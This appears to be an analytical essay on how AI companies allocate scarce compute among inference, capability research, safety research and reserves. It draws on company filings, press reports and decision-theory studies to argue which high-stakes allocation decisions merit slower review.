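# How AI organisations should make high-stakes decisions about compute

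## How AI companies use compute and who decides

Compute is the computing capacity of AI chips over time. Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use it to train the models, run them for customers and do research. They spend billions of dollars a year on it and still have less than their teams and customers want. In April 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the journalist Tae Kim that his company had been short of compute for years. He said that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they have, and that the most intense conversations inside OpenAI are about dividing it (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*).

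When compute is scarce, a company that gives a large block of it to one use takes it from another. The opportunity cost of the decision is the value of the best use the company gives up. Many decisions about compute are small, and a researcher can undo them by the next morning. Others tie up tens of thousands of chips for months, and a few may affect people who have no connection with the company.

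The AI industry measures compute in several units. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Another measure is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, which is 10^25 or more for a large model. Engineers describe data centres by their electrical power. For example, Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it was leasing more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Company accounts measure compute in money. The published figures are hard to interpret because these units don't convert into one another at a fixed rate.

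### The uses of compute

Inference means running a trained model. When somebody asks ChatGPT a question, chips in a data centre compute the reply. Long or difficult tasks occupy more chips for longer. Some of this work brings in no revenue. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), published by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025. Based on reporting by The Information, it attributes roughly $4 billion of that to people who pay nothing.

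Capability research covers the experiments and training runs a company does to make its models more capable. In a typical experiment, researchers train a small model, or change one step in the training of a larger one, and check whether the result improves. They use the results of many experiments to plan a large run, in which the company trains the model it intends to release.

Large training runs probably take the smaller part of an AI company's research compute. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024 at about $5 billion. For the final training run of GPT-4.5, a large model from that period, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a duration of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values give 86 million chip-hours and a cost of about $130 million. The high values give 396 million chip-hours and about $1.2 billion,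 which is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The run would have cost that much only if all three estimates were off in the same direction. The other runs behind OpenAI's releases at the time were probably smaller. Epoch's upper estimate for the video model Sora Turbo is 10^26 operations, which would cost around $200 million at $3 per chip-hour if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Most of the money therefore probably went to experiments, preparatory runs and models that OpenAI did not release.

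Safety research is work meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), monitoring and testing, and it needs the same chips as capability research. Few figures are available for how much compute it uses. The economist Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic put safety at about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said of OpenAI's September 2026 model Astra that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, but he gave no number. Any number would also depend on how the company separates safety research from capability research, since a method for catching a model's mistakes can also make the model a better product. Capability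 progress that results from safety work is called capability spillover.

A company's own staff also use its models to write code, and they use AI agents, which are programs built on a model that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to test software or analyse results. Anthropic's model Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Internal use is technically inference, but much of it serves the company's research, and Anthropic records it under research and development in its accounts.

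The remaining use is reserve capacity, which a company leaves unassigned so that it can replace failed chips, absorb a jump in demand or start an unplanned project. Until then, the company can use these chips for jobs that it is willing to interrupt. OpenAI had something similar by 2024. Its researchers could request "flex" compute beyond the budget between quarterly budget meetings (Fortune, 2024).

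### Four kinds of decision

Companies make four different decisions about compute, at different times and usually with different people in the room.

AI companies decide how much compute to buy long before they use it, because data centres take years to build. They order capacity without knowing what customers will want or what their researchers will find. Brockman told Kim that OpenAI estimates demand for the capability it expects to have in 6, 12 and 18 months. Anthropic links its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. By November 2026, Anthropic's long-term commitments, mostly for compute, came to $900.9 billion.

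When the capacity arrives, the company splits it between broad uses. A use's compute share is the fraction of the organisation's compute that it gets over a stated period. That share can fall even as the amount of compute the use gets rises. Gan's model assumes that a company's installed compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a team with a constant 5 percent share would have twice as much compute after six months, and a team whose share fell from 5 to 3 percent would still have a fifth more than it started with.

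Somebody must then decide which project gets the chips within each share. Many of these choices come up every quarter or every week. Most involve little compute, but they are hard to make well because nobody knows beforehand which experiment will work, and the people who understand a project best are usually the ones asking for its compute.

Companies decide separately whether to commit a large block of chips to a single training run, even though a run is formally just another project. The chips have to be connected and work together for weeks or months, so managers cannot assemble a run from whatever chips are free. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 chips. During a run of that size, other research has to wait or use less compute.

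The four decisions constrain one another, sometimes unintentionally. Suppose executives give research 60 percent of a company's compute and later approve a training run that needs two-thirds of that. The run then uses 40 percent of the company's compute, leaving 20 percent for all the experiments, a figure nobody chose. Purchases also limit later choices. Anthropic has warned investors that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its actual needs. Gan reads this as applying, for example, to chips the company no longer needs once training ends.

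### What the published splits count

Outsiders know something about how AI companies split compute between customers and research, but much less about how they divide it within those categories. In September 2024, OpenAI shared documents with investors that journalists later saw. Press reports based on them put the company's 2024 compute costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost amortised, or spread, over "multiple years". Amortisation makes the year's expense smaller than the year's use. Epoch AI assumed a period of two years and so doubled the research figure to $2 billion. On those numbers, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute, and inference took about 26 percent of the total.

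That percentage is uncertain. OpenAI's documents use a projection for the last quarter of 2024, and they presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. The Information has also reported a higher figure of $2.4 billion for OpenAI's spending on inference and hosting in 2024, which Sevilla and colleagues cite. That figure would make the share about 32 percent.

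Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI's 2025 inference costs from its revenue. OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion and reportedly kept 33 percent of it after paying for inference, which implies inference costs of about $8.8 billion. They take inference to be 40 percent of the company's compute. Their separate estimate of $15 billion for R&D spending implies a similar inference share of 37 percent. OpenAI's audited accounts for the year, which later reached the press, show $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. These totals support the revenue figure and are consistent with the estimated compute spending, but they cannot confirm how OpenAI divided that spending.

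Anthropic's figures have a firmer basis, because the company had to file them with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It published its registration statement on October 26, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, and filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most $2.38 billion of this, or 27 percent, went to serving paying customers. The upper bound was 44 percent for the first half of 2025 and, according to Gan, 38 percent for the whole year. Total spending that year was $7.3 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so the upper bound for the second half was about 35 percent.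 These are upper bounds because they count the entire cost of revenue as compute, and it can include other expenses.

| Company and period | Inference or serving share of compute spending | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 26% | Users of OpenAI's own services; Microsoft's products presumably left out | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 40% | Paying and free users | Sevilla and colleagues |
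| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% | Paying customers | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | At most 38% | Paying customers | Gan |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | Paying customers | Tom's Hardware |

The two companies' shares for 2025, 40 and 38 percent, are not directly comparable because only OpenAI's includes free users. They accounted for nearly half of its inference spending, and without them its share drops to roughly a fifth. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. Including that sum raises the upper bound on Anthropic's share for that period from 27 to 34 percent.

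The share going to Anthropic's customers fell even though spending on them rose 2.3-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, because spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Anthropic states that demand for its models has consistently exceeded the compute it has, so the customers' share reflects what the company chose to give them rather than how much service they wanted.

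A use's share of spending also differs from its share of chips when some chips cost more than others. Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds the capacity in its long-term contracts, and pays more per unit for it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that the company had $5 billion of capacity on short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, when its compute and infrastructure expenses were about $10 billion. Suppose a company rents 75 chips for several years at $2 an hour each and another 25 at short notice at $4 an hour each, and uses the 25 to serve customers. Serving customers then takes 25 percent of the chips but 40 percent of the spending.

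Differences between contracts and between chips add to the problem. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 percent within a year, according to figures from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis reported by Hindustan Times, so two identical chips in the same building can cost very different amounts. Anthropic also runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which do different amounts of work per hour, and it doesn't publish the proportions. Its expenses begin when capacity becomes available, regardless of demand in that period. A fall from 44 to 27 percent is large enough to suggest a real shift, though part of it could come from prices, but an outsider can't infer anything about chips from a difference of two or three points between companies.

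### Who decides

OpenAI has described its arrangements in the most detail. Brockman said in 2025 that top executives set the split between research and products, research leaders divide the research share among projects, and a small team moves chips from one job to the next. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI held quarterly budget meetings and that teams could request flex compute between them. Fortune's unnamed sources said that higher-ups routinely rejected flex requests from the Superalignment team, a safety group that OpenAI had publicly promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured. Their account concerns only one team, but it suggests that whoever decides on requests between budgets has considerable power over how compute is actually split.

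OpenAI's executives sometimes settle a conflict by closing a product. In 2026 they cancelled Sora, the company's video service. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was concentrating on fewer things for several reasons, including the number of competitors, the speed of the technology and a shortage of compute. He said the company could not prioritise entertainment over its other work, and that such decisions are painful and have continuing downstream effects.

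In a filing quoted by Gan, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one unit can replace another. It divides the pool among research, model development, customers and internal use, but Tom's Hardware notes that it does not disclose how it decides the split. A shared pool lets managers move chips to wherever they are worth most that week. But no use has its own share unless somebody sets one aside, so each team's supply depends on what the planners currently think of its work.

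The filing is clearer about who has final authority in the company. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary question, according to Mint. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects directors who are to form a majority of the board, although the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Shareholders and directors do not assign chips to experiments, so these rules show who could intervene but not who normally decides. The founders do take part directly in acquiring compute. In March 2026, co-founder Tom Brown visited Elon Musk to arrange to rent capacity from Musk's company, and chief executive Dario Amodei telephoned Meta's chief AI officer to seek more, the Wall Street Journal reported. Meta decided against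 it for the time being.

Google has a formal process for allocating compute, but its co-founder Sergey Brin has sometimes bypassed it to move capacity to projects he considers important, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. They also said that Demis Hassabis, who ran the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, until August 2026, had expressed frustration at how little compute went to long-term research. Interventions like Brin's may rescue a good project that the process has undervalued, but they also leave the other teams less sure how much compute they have.

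Seniority does not guarantee compute either. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher who had left to start his own company, and put him to work on projects that included Gemini, its main family of models. Less than two years later he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Somebody had to judge that the other project was worth more. Shazeer left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, though the Journal, which reported these events, does not state that the cut was his reason for leaving.

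### What makes a decision high-stakes

Most decisions about compute deserve little ceremony. Four tests help to pick out the ones that deserve more.

- **Size** is the compute at issue, measured against the organisation's total for the same period. A thousand chips are a rounding error at OpenAI and may be everything that a start-up has.
- **Difficulty of reversal** is the cost of undoing the decision later. Chips can usually go back to their previous job, but the hours already spent on the wrong one are gone, and so are the results that another team would have had by then.
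- **Harm to people outside the organisation** covers losses that fall on those who had no say. Investors and staff have accepted some of the risk of a failed project. The victims of a cyberattack by a badly controlled model have not.
- **Effect on later choices** is the extent to which the decision opens or closes options, through contracts, customers' expectations or the tools that the next project will rely on.

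The tests do not add up to a score, because a decision can be high-stakes on one of them alone.

An experiment that runs on 1,000 chips for one day uses 24,000 chip-hours and costs about $48,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Even on Epoch's low figures, the final run for GPT-4.5 used 3,600 times as much compute. If the idea fails, the team has lost a day, and the next experiment can go ahead as planned. The stakes can still be high if the experiment could harm people outside the company. For example, researchers might test whether a model can break into computer systems, using machines connected to the internet. That experiment could do serious damage despite its low price.

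A product launch that uses chips borrowed from research is harder to classify. Suppose a company moves 20,000 chips from research for three weeks to cope with a rush of new users. The loan comes to about 10 million chip-hours, or $20 million at the same price. Managers can formally reverse it at any time, but in practice research will get the chips back only if demand falls or new capacity arrives. If the new users stay, taking the chips back means slowing or withdrawing a service they have come to rely on. The company has then changed its split between customers and research without deciding to. The loan's effect on later choices therefore matters more than its size, and agreeing a return date before the launch would remove much of the difficulty. The risk to outsiders depends on what the company is launching. More capacity for a familiar model adds little risk, while a model with new and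 dangerous abilities would need scrutiny however few borrowed chips it ran on.

A frontier training run, which is intended to produce a model at or beyond the current limit of capability, is high-stakes on every test. It can occupy 100,000 chips or more for months. Managers can stop it at any time and save the remaining chip-hours, but they cannot recover the chip-hours already used or the experiments that other teams did not run.

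Training a model may also put outsiders at risk before anyone releases it. Gan's model of catastrophic risk distinguishes "state risk", which accumulates for as long as models of a given capability exist and are in use, from "step risk", which comes with each gain in capability because training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. Gan assumes this distinction rather than measuring it, and splits the total risk evenly between the two for lack of a better estimate. But at least one developer has acted as if training needed its own precautions. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express.

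A newly trained model also writes code and runs experiments for its successor, so a stronger model speeds up later research. Gan assumes a tenfold increase in research speed, for the same compute, over the whole takeoff period (the months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at almost all mental work). Competition leaves a company little time between finishing one large run and deciding on the next. By the dates that Sevilla and colleagues use, GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only about four months before a successor replaced it.

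## When a slower decision is worth its cost

If a company's leading model stays ahead for only about four months, it is expensive to spend one of them deciding what to do with the next block of chips. For a few decisions the month is still well spent. The argument for deliberation has four premises:

1. The allocation is hard to undo.
2. The company can learn more before it commits itself.
3. What it learns could change its choice.
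4. The expected gain from choosing better exceeds the cost of waiting.

A slower decision is worthwhile only when all four conditions hold. A harmless overnight test on 1,000 chips does not meet the first, so a committee review would only delay it.

### Which allocations are hard to undo

In his letter to shareholders for 2015, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, gave managers a popular way to sort decisions by whether they can be reversed. He called those that can't be reversed one-way doors, or Type 1 decisions, and wanted people to make them slowly and after wide consultation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016). Most decisions are two-way doors, which a company can reverse if they turn out badly, he wrote in a passage quoted in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren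 Buffett’s*.

Bezos worried mainly that large organisations that use the slow process for everything become sluggish, needlessly afraid of risk and less inventive. In a footnote quoted by Business Insider, he wrote that companies that habitually make irreversible decisions by the quick process fail before they get large, so their example is easy to overlook. His successor, Andy Jassy, repeated the distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions in Amazon's 2024 shareholder letter and added that staff can make reversible ones "quickly and locally".

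A slower decision can be worthwhile even though a manager can nearly always reassign chips within hours. Lost chip-hours, contracts and customers' expectations can make an allocation of compute hard to reverse. People also find it hard to abandon an allocation they chose themselves.

The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in an experiment published in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice-president and divide its research money. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, and the other half read that somebody else had chosen. All of them then saw figures for the following years, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen the division themselves and then seen it do badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other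 three groups gave it roughly $8 million to $9 million on average.

The participants were students dividing imaginary money in a single sitting, so the effect may not be the same size in a company where colleagues can object. But research leaders face a similar task each quarter when a project they backed has disappointing results. If the same effect occurs there, an allocation is reversible in practice only when the company has set a date to review it and someone other than its sponsor does the review.

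### What a company can learn by waiting

The idea that waiting can have a value of its own comes partly from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied choices such as whether to develop wild land. Development is permanent, whereas preserving the land for now leaves both options open. Nobody knows what either will be worth, but people will know more later.

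Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the problem to two periods. Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefits in each period, with 0 for preserving and 1 for developing, and let θ stand for whatever is still unknown. A planner who preserves the land now, and will learn θ before choosing again, can expect

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

where E is the average over the possible values of θ. A planner who preserves the land but overlooks the chance to learn will choose for the second period on the basis of averages, and expects only

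B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Learning what development is worth before deciding whether to develop never lowers the expected benefit, and any increase is the option value. Suppose development will turn out to be worth either +10 or −10, with equal probability, and preservation is worth 0. A planner who finds out first will develop only in the good case and can expect 5, while one who decides using the average expects 0. Developing at once therefore gives up an option value of 5.

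Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). For example, a facility might cost 900 to build and earn 100 in its first year, then either 150 or 50 a year for ever, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, its expected earnings are worth 1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of 200, enough for most companies to approve the project. But a company that waits a year will know which income to expect and can build only if it is 150, for a profit of 750. The chance of that is one in two, so the expected profit from waiting, discounted by a year, is 341. The option to postpone is therefore worth 141, the difference between 341 and 200.

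Fisher proved that the two approaches are formally equivalent. His comparison shows that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. An OECD chapter likewise lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the three conditions. It mentions fishing fleets as the usual example of equipment that is hard to convert to another use. A long lease on a data centre that suits only one kind of work is a similar commitment.

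*The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, says in its abstract that it may be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. But two features of compute weaken the case for waiting.

Chips do not earn money for ever. Suppose the facility costs 300 and will be obsolete five years from now, whenever the company builds it. It earns 100 in the first year and then, with equal probability, either 150 or 50 in each of the remaining four. Ignoring interest, building now has an expected profit of 200. If the company waits a year and the cost is still 300, it will build only if the facility would earn 150 a year. That gives it an even chance of a profit of 300, or an expected profit of 150. The company learns as much by waiting as before, but it loses a fifth of the facility's useful life.

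An AI company can also learn much of what it wants to know only by acting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information about the consequences of development comes with time, whether or not anyone develops. This assumption fits some questions about compute. A company that waits a month may see next month's demand, a rival's new model or the results of a safety test already under way. But to find out whether a training method that works on small models will also work on one a hundred times larger, the company has to train something. It can start with a medium-sized run and so commit only part of the compute.

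### When a review can change the choice

Information is useful to a company only if it could change the company's choice. A small example shows how much a review can be worth. A company is considering a new allocation that gains 100 with probability 0.7 and loses 200 with probability 0.3. Keeping the old allocation gives 0. Switching now has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, so it is slightly better than not switching.

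Suppose instead that it first orders a review that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether the new allocation is good or bad. Four things can happen:

- The allocation is good and the review approves it, with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The allocation is good and the review rejects it, with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.
- The allocation is bad and the review rejects it, with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.
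- The allocation is bad and the review approves it, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

If the company switches only after an approval, its expected result is 0.56 × 100 − 0.06 × 200 = 44. Switching after a rejection as well would change that by 0.14 × 100 − 0.24 × 200 = −34, so the company should not switch after a rejection. The review raises the expected result from 10 to 44, so its value of information is 34, and the company should be willing to wait for it if the delay would lose no more than that.

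Now suppose the company can undo the allocation early, so that a failure loses 20 rather than 200. Switching at once is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64. Switching despite a rejection still adds 0.14 × 100 − 0.24 × 20 = 9.2. The company should therefore switch whatever the result of the review, so time spent on the review is wasted. If it followed the review's result anyway, its expected result would fall to 54.8.

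| Loss if the new allocation fails | Expected result of switching now | Best expected result with the review | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 44 | 34 |
| 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

The accuracy of the review matters as much as the size of the loss. With a loss of 200, a review that is right 60 percent of the time is worth 8, but at 54 percent it is worth almost nothing. If the loss is only 20, a review would have to be right more than 92 percent of the time to affect the choice, and even a perfect one would be worth only 6.

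Nobody at a real company knows these probabilities, and a manager who wants a delay can always claim that the review will be accurate. The calculation is still useful because people must name a finding that would change their choice. If they can't name one, they have no reason to wait for the review. Methods such as the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and looks for the causes, may help them find one.

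A company can also have the decisive information and override it. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the freezing weather forecast for the launch would make the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints too stiff to work. They recommended waiting for at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA had already postponed the flight several times. Its managers disputed the engineers' evidence, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked privately for about half an hour and withdrew the recommendation, although their engineers still objected. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

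The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also described how NASA's attempt to fly more often had strained the whole programme. By the reasoning above, the case for waiting was very strong. Waiting for warmer weather would have taken days, the possible loss was enormous and permanent, and the people best placed to judge had already advised against launching. After the accident, NASA did not fly a shuttle for 32 months.

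The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that over several years NASA and Thiokol had seen damage to the rings on flights that returned safely, and had come to regard it as acceptable. She did not think managers had knowingly taken a reckless risk to keep to a schedule. On her account, more time alone might not have helped, because the same people would have judged the same data by the same standards. *Challenger* is also a single case, well known because it ended in disaster, and no presidential commission investigated the launches that went ahead over an engineer's objection and succeeded. Both accounts support a review by people who can say no and who did not set the standards they are checking.

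### What a delay costs

People who argue about delay often talk as if the chips would stand idle until somebody decided. Usually they do not. The old jobs continue, or other work takes their place, and the company loses only the difference:

cost of delay = time waited × (value of the best use per week − value of the use that continues per week) + value of any lead lost to rivals.

Suppose a company takes two weeks to decide whether to move 20,000 chips to a new project. The chips supply 6.72 million chip-hours in that time. If the new project would produce $3 of value per chip-hour and the present jobs produce $2.50, the delay costs about $3.4 million, ignoring any effect on competition with rivals. If the chips sat idle, it would cost $20.2 million. A company that is short of compute normally has a queue of jobs almost as valuable as the one it is considering, so it can keep the cost of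 delay low by running them while it decides. The exception is a large training run that needs many connected chips at once. If managers clear the chips beforehand and hold them empty during the review, the company loses nearly all the value the run would have produced in that time.

The formula also shows whether the review in the example is worthwhile. Suppose the gain of 100 accumulates evenly over 50 weeks and the loss of 200 comes all at once. Each week of delay then loses 2 if the new allocation is good and the review approves it, which has a probability of 0.56. Otherwise, the company either keeps the old allocation or makes a mistake that waiting does not make worse. The expected loss from delay is therefore 1.12 a week. A four-week review loses about 4.5 this way, compared with its benefit of 34. Without competition, the company could spend 30 weeks on the review before the delay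 cancelled the benefit.

Competition can reverse this result. If waiting the same four weeks also meant losing a lead worth 40, the company should switch at once. Where competition is intense, the lost lead may be the largest item in the calculation, and it is also the hardest to estimate.

### Fast and slow companies

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) found that companies can decide quickly without being careless. Eisenhardt studied eight makers of small computers in 1984 and 1985, when technology and competition in the industry were changing quickly. Her team interviewed every member of each firm's top management and reconstructed one or two major decisions per firm, asking about dates and events rather than opinions. Four firms took between six weeks and four months over a decision, with an average of 2.8 months by her calculation. The other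 four took between six and 18 months, with an average of 14.

The fast firms used more information than the slow ones, but of a different kind. Their executives tracked orders, cash and engineering milestones daily or weekly, so they already understood the business when a decision came up. The slow firms had few such figures. One of them, which Eisenhardt calls Omicron, spent about six months forecasting technical trends.

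The fast firms also considered more alternatives at the same time. When a firm with the pseudonym Zap needed cash, it negotiated with several possible partners while exploring bank loans, venture capital and a sale of shares. The preferred partner withdrew, but Zap's president quickly made a deal with the next one, and the whole process took three months. Executives at a slow firm, Presidential, spent nine months on a single product option. When it collapsed, they had no alternative and needed five more months to find one. Eisenhardt cites later work by Staw to suggest that people who pursue several options are also less personally invested in each, and drop a bad one sooner.

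Long delays did not guarantee thorough analysis either. At another slow firm, Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on a single product option for most of a year. His colleagues rejected it less than a month before a deadline, and he then chose a different product that nobody had seriously analysed. Omicron's chief executive, under pressure from his board, chose a strategy he had never discussed within the firm.

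The fast firms did better afterwards. All four increased their sales, one of them by 500 percent, while one slow firm went bankrupt and another lost 30 percent of its sales. Eisenhardt calls this evidence tenuous and warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive could be fatal. The study covered only eight firms, and each chief executive proposed the decisions to be studied. Poor performance may also have slowed decisions, since executives with a failing product and no money face harder choices.

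Larger studies have since tested the link between speed and performance, with mixed results. *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003) used data collected from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000, and found that firms that decided faster had higher growth and profits. *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) reviews other studies. A 1991 study found a benefit in fast-changing industries but not in slow-changing ones. A 2005 study found that new firms that decided fast were less likely to survive. A 2002 case study followed a firm that decided faster and faster until it went bankrupt.

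Shepherd and colleagues suspected that these studies disagreed because they overlooked the conditions in each firm's market. A firm can recover from a mistake more easily in a growing market with plentiful resources, whereas one bad decision may put a firm out of business in a hostile market. They surveyed top managers about 117 strategic decisions at UK firms and found that the effect of speed on decision quality did depend on these conditions. The largest AI companies have rapidly growing sales and investors willing to pay for mistakes, so on this reasoning speed should suit them better than it suits most firms. It should suit a start-up less if the start-up has staked its only cluster on one run, because it may not recover from a mistake.

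*Fast or Slow* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) combined 127 studies of several kinds of speed. The overall effect of decision speed on performance was 0.21. If this is an ordinary correlation, decision speed is associated with about 4 percent of the variation in performance. The effect of how quickly firms carried out their decisions was almost the same, at 0.22. A company that takes a week to approve a project and a month to move the chips may gain more by speeding up the move than by shortening the discussion.

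These studies measure growth, profit, survival and how well decisions served the firm. They do not measure effects on people outside the firm, which limits their use for the few decisions in which a company could seriously harm others.

### The case for speed

In his 2016 letter on Amazon's website, Bezos advised managers to make most decisions with about 70 percent of the information they wish they had. AI companies have more specific reasons to hurry.

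A company can't save unused chip-hours for later, as it can with money. At $2 per chip-hour, a week of 100,000 chips costs $33.6 million, whether or not they do anything useful. Research results also feed into later research, so a project that starts a month late may delay several others. These delays can happen even when every chip is in use, if the chips are running less valuable work.

Delay can also serve as a veto, because someone who opposes an allocation can block it without winning the argument by asking for more studies until the opportunity has passed. An executive at Presidential told Eisenhardt that deciding by consensus "essentially gave everyone veto power". The fast firms in her study avoided this by letting everyone speak and, if disagreement remained, leaving the choice to the chief executive and the manager responsible for that area. Delay can block safety work as well as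 capability projects. A safety team that waits three months for chips to test a model may receive them after the model's release, even though nobody refused the request.

Postponing a decision is also a choice to keep the present allocation for now. The old allocation often looks safe only because nobody has to defend it. In the example, we assumed its value was 0. If demand has shifted and keeping the old allocation would lose 30, the new one is better by 130 if it succeeds and worse by 170 if it fails. The advantage of switching at once then rises from 10 to 40, and the value of the review falls from 34 to about 23. A fair review therefore has to be as critical of the present use of the chips as of the proposed one.

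The most serious objection to a slower decision is that a cautious company may lose its lead to rivals without making anybody safer. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The statement said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

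The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, says a company with a lead can "burn" it by spending the extra time on safety, and won't fall behind until the lead runs out. In his view, a company without a lead that slows down is dropping out of the race, and the companies that stay in it will go on creating the risks it wanted to avoid. Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training runs in 2026 over safety or security concerns, so competition does not make waiting impossible, but neither company could wait indefinitely without falling behind.

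The value of a lead depends on what the rival does. Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In his invented figures, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if the more careful country wins and 60 percent if its rival does. If the rival is rushing, the careful country reduces the risk by rushing too. But if neither rushes, the risk is 10 percent, and it rises to 50 percent if one of them starts. Holding back is then the better choice even without an enforceable agreement, provided that each side expects the other to hold back and cares enough about the risk. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who went further. He argued in 2026 that the danger was already great enough for a single laboratory to stop, and that this would make it easier for others to follow.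 Zvi was not yet persuaded, but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

A company that weighs these arguments on its own is likely to give speed too much weight when the possible losses fall on others, because it bears all the harm from losing its lead but only part of the harm from a serious accident. Suppose that 180 of the 200 at risk in the example would fall on people outside the company. If the company counted only its own loss of 20, it would conclude that the review could not change its choice and would go ahead at once. When everyone's losses are counted, the review is worth 34.

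## Buying compute and dividing it between customers and research

A company that is unsure how much compute it will need can postpone the purchase, but the compute will then arrive later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Anthropic therefore had to decide at the start of 2026 how much compute to have in 2027. The amount a company buys limits how much its managers can later divide between customers and research.

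### What a purchase commits a company to

In September 2026, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. It would owe about 80 percent of this even if it didn't use the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the company's prospectus. Anthropic promised Google at least $111.1 billion by July 2033 and Amazon $110 billion by April 2036, and it must pay the difference if it uses less.

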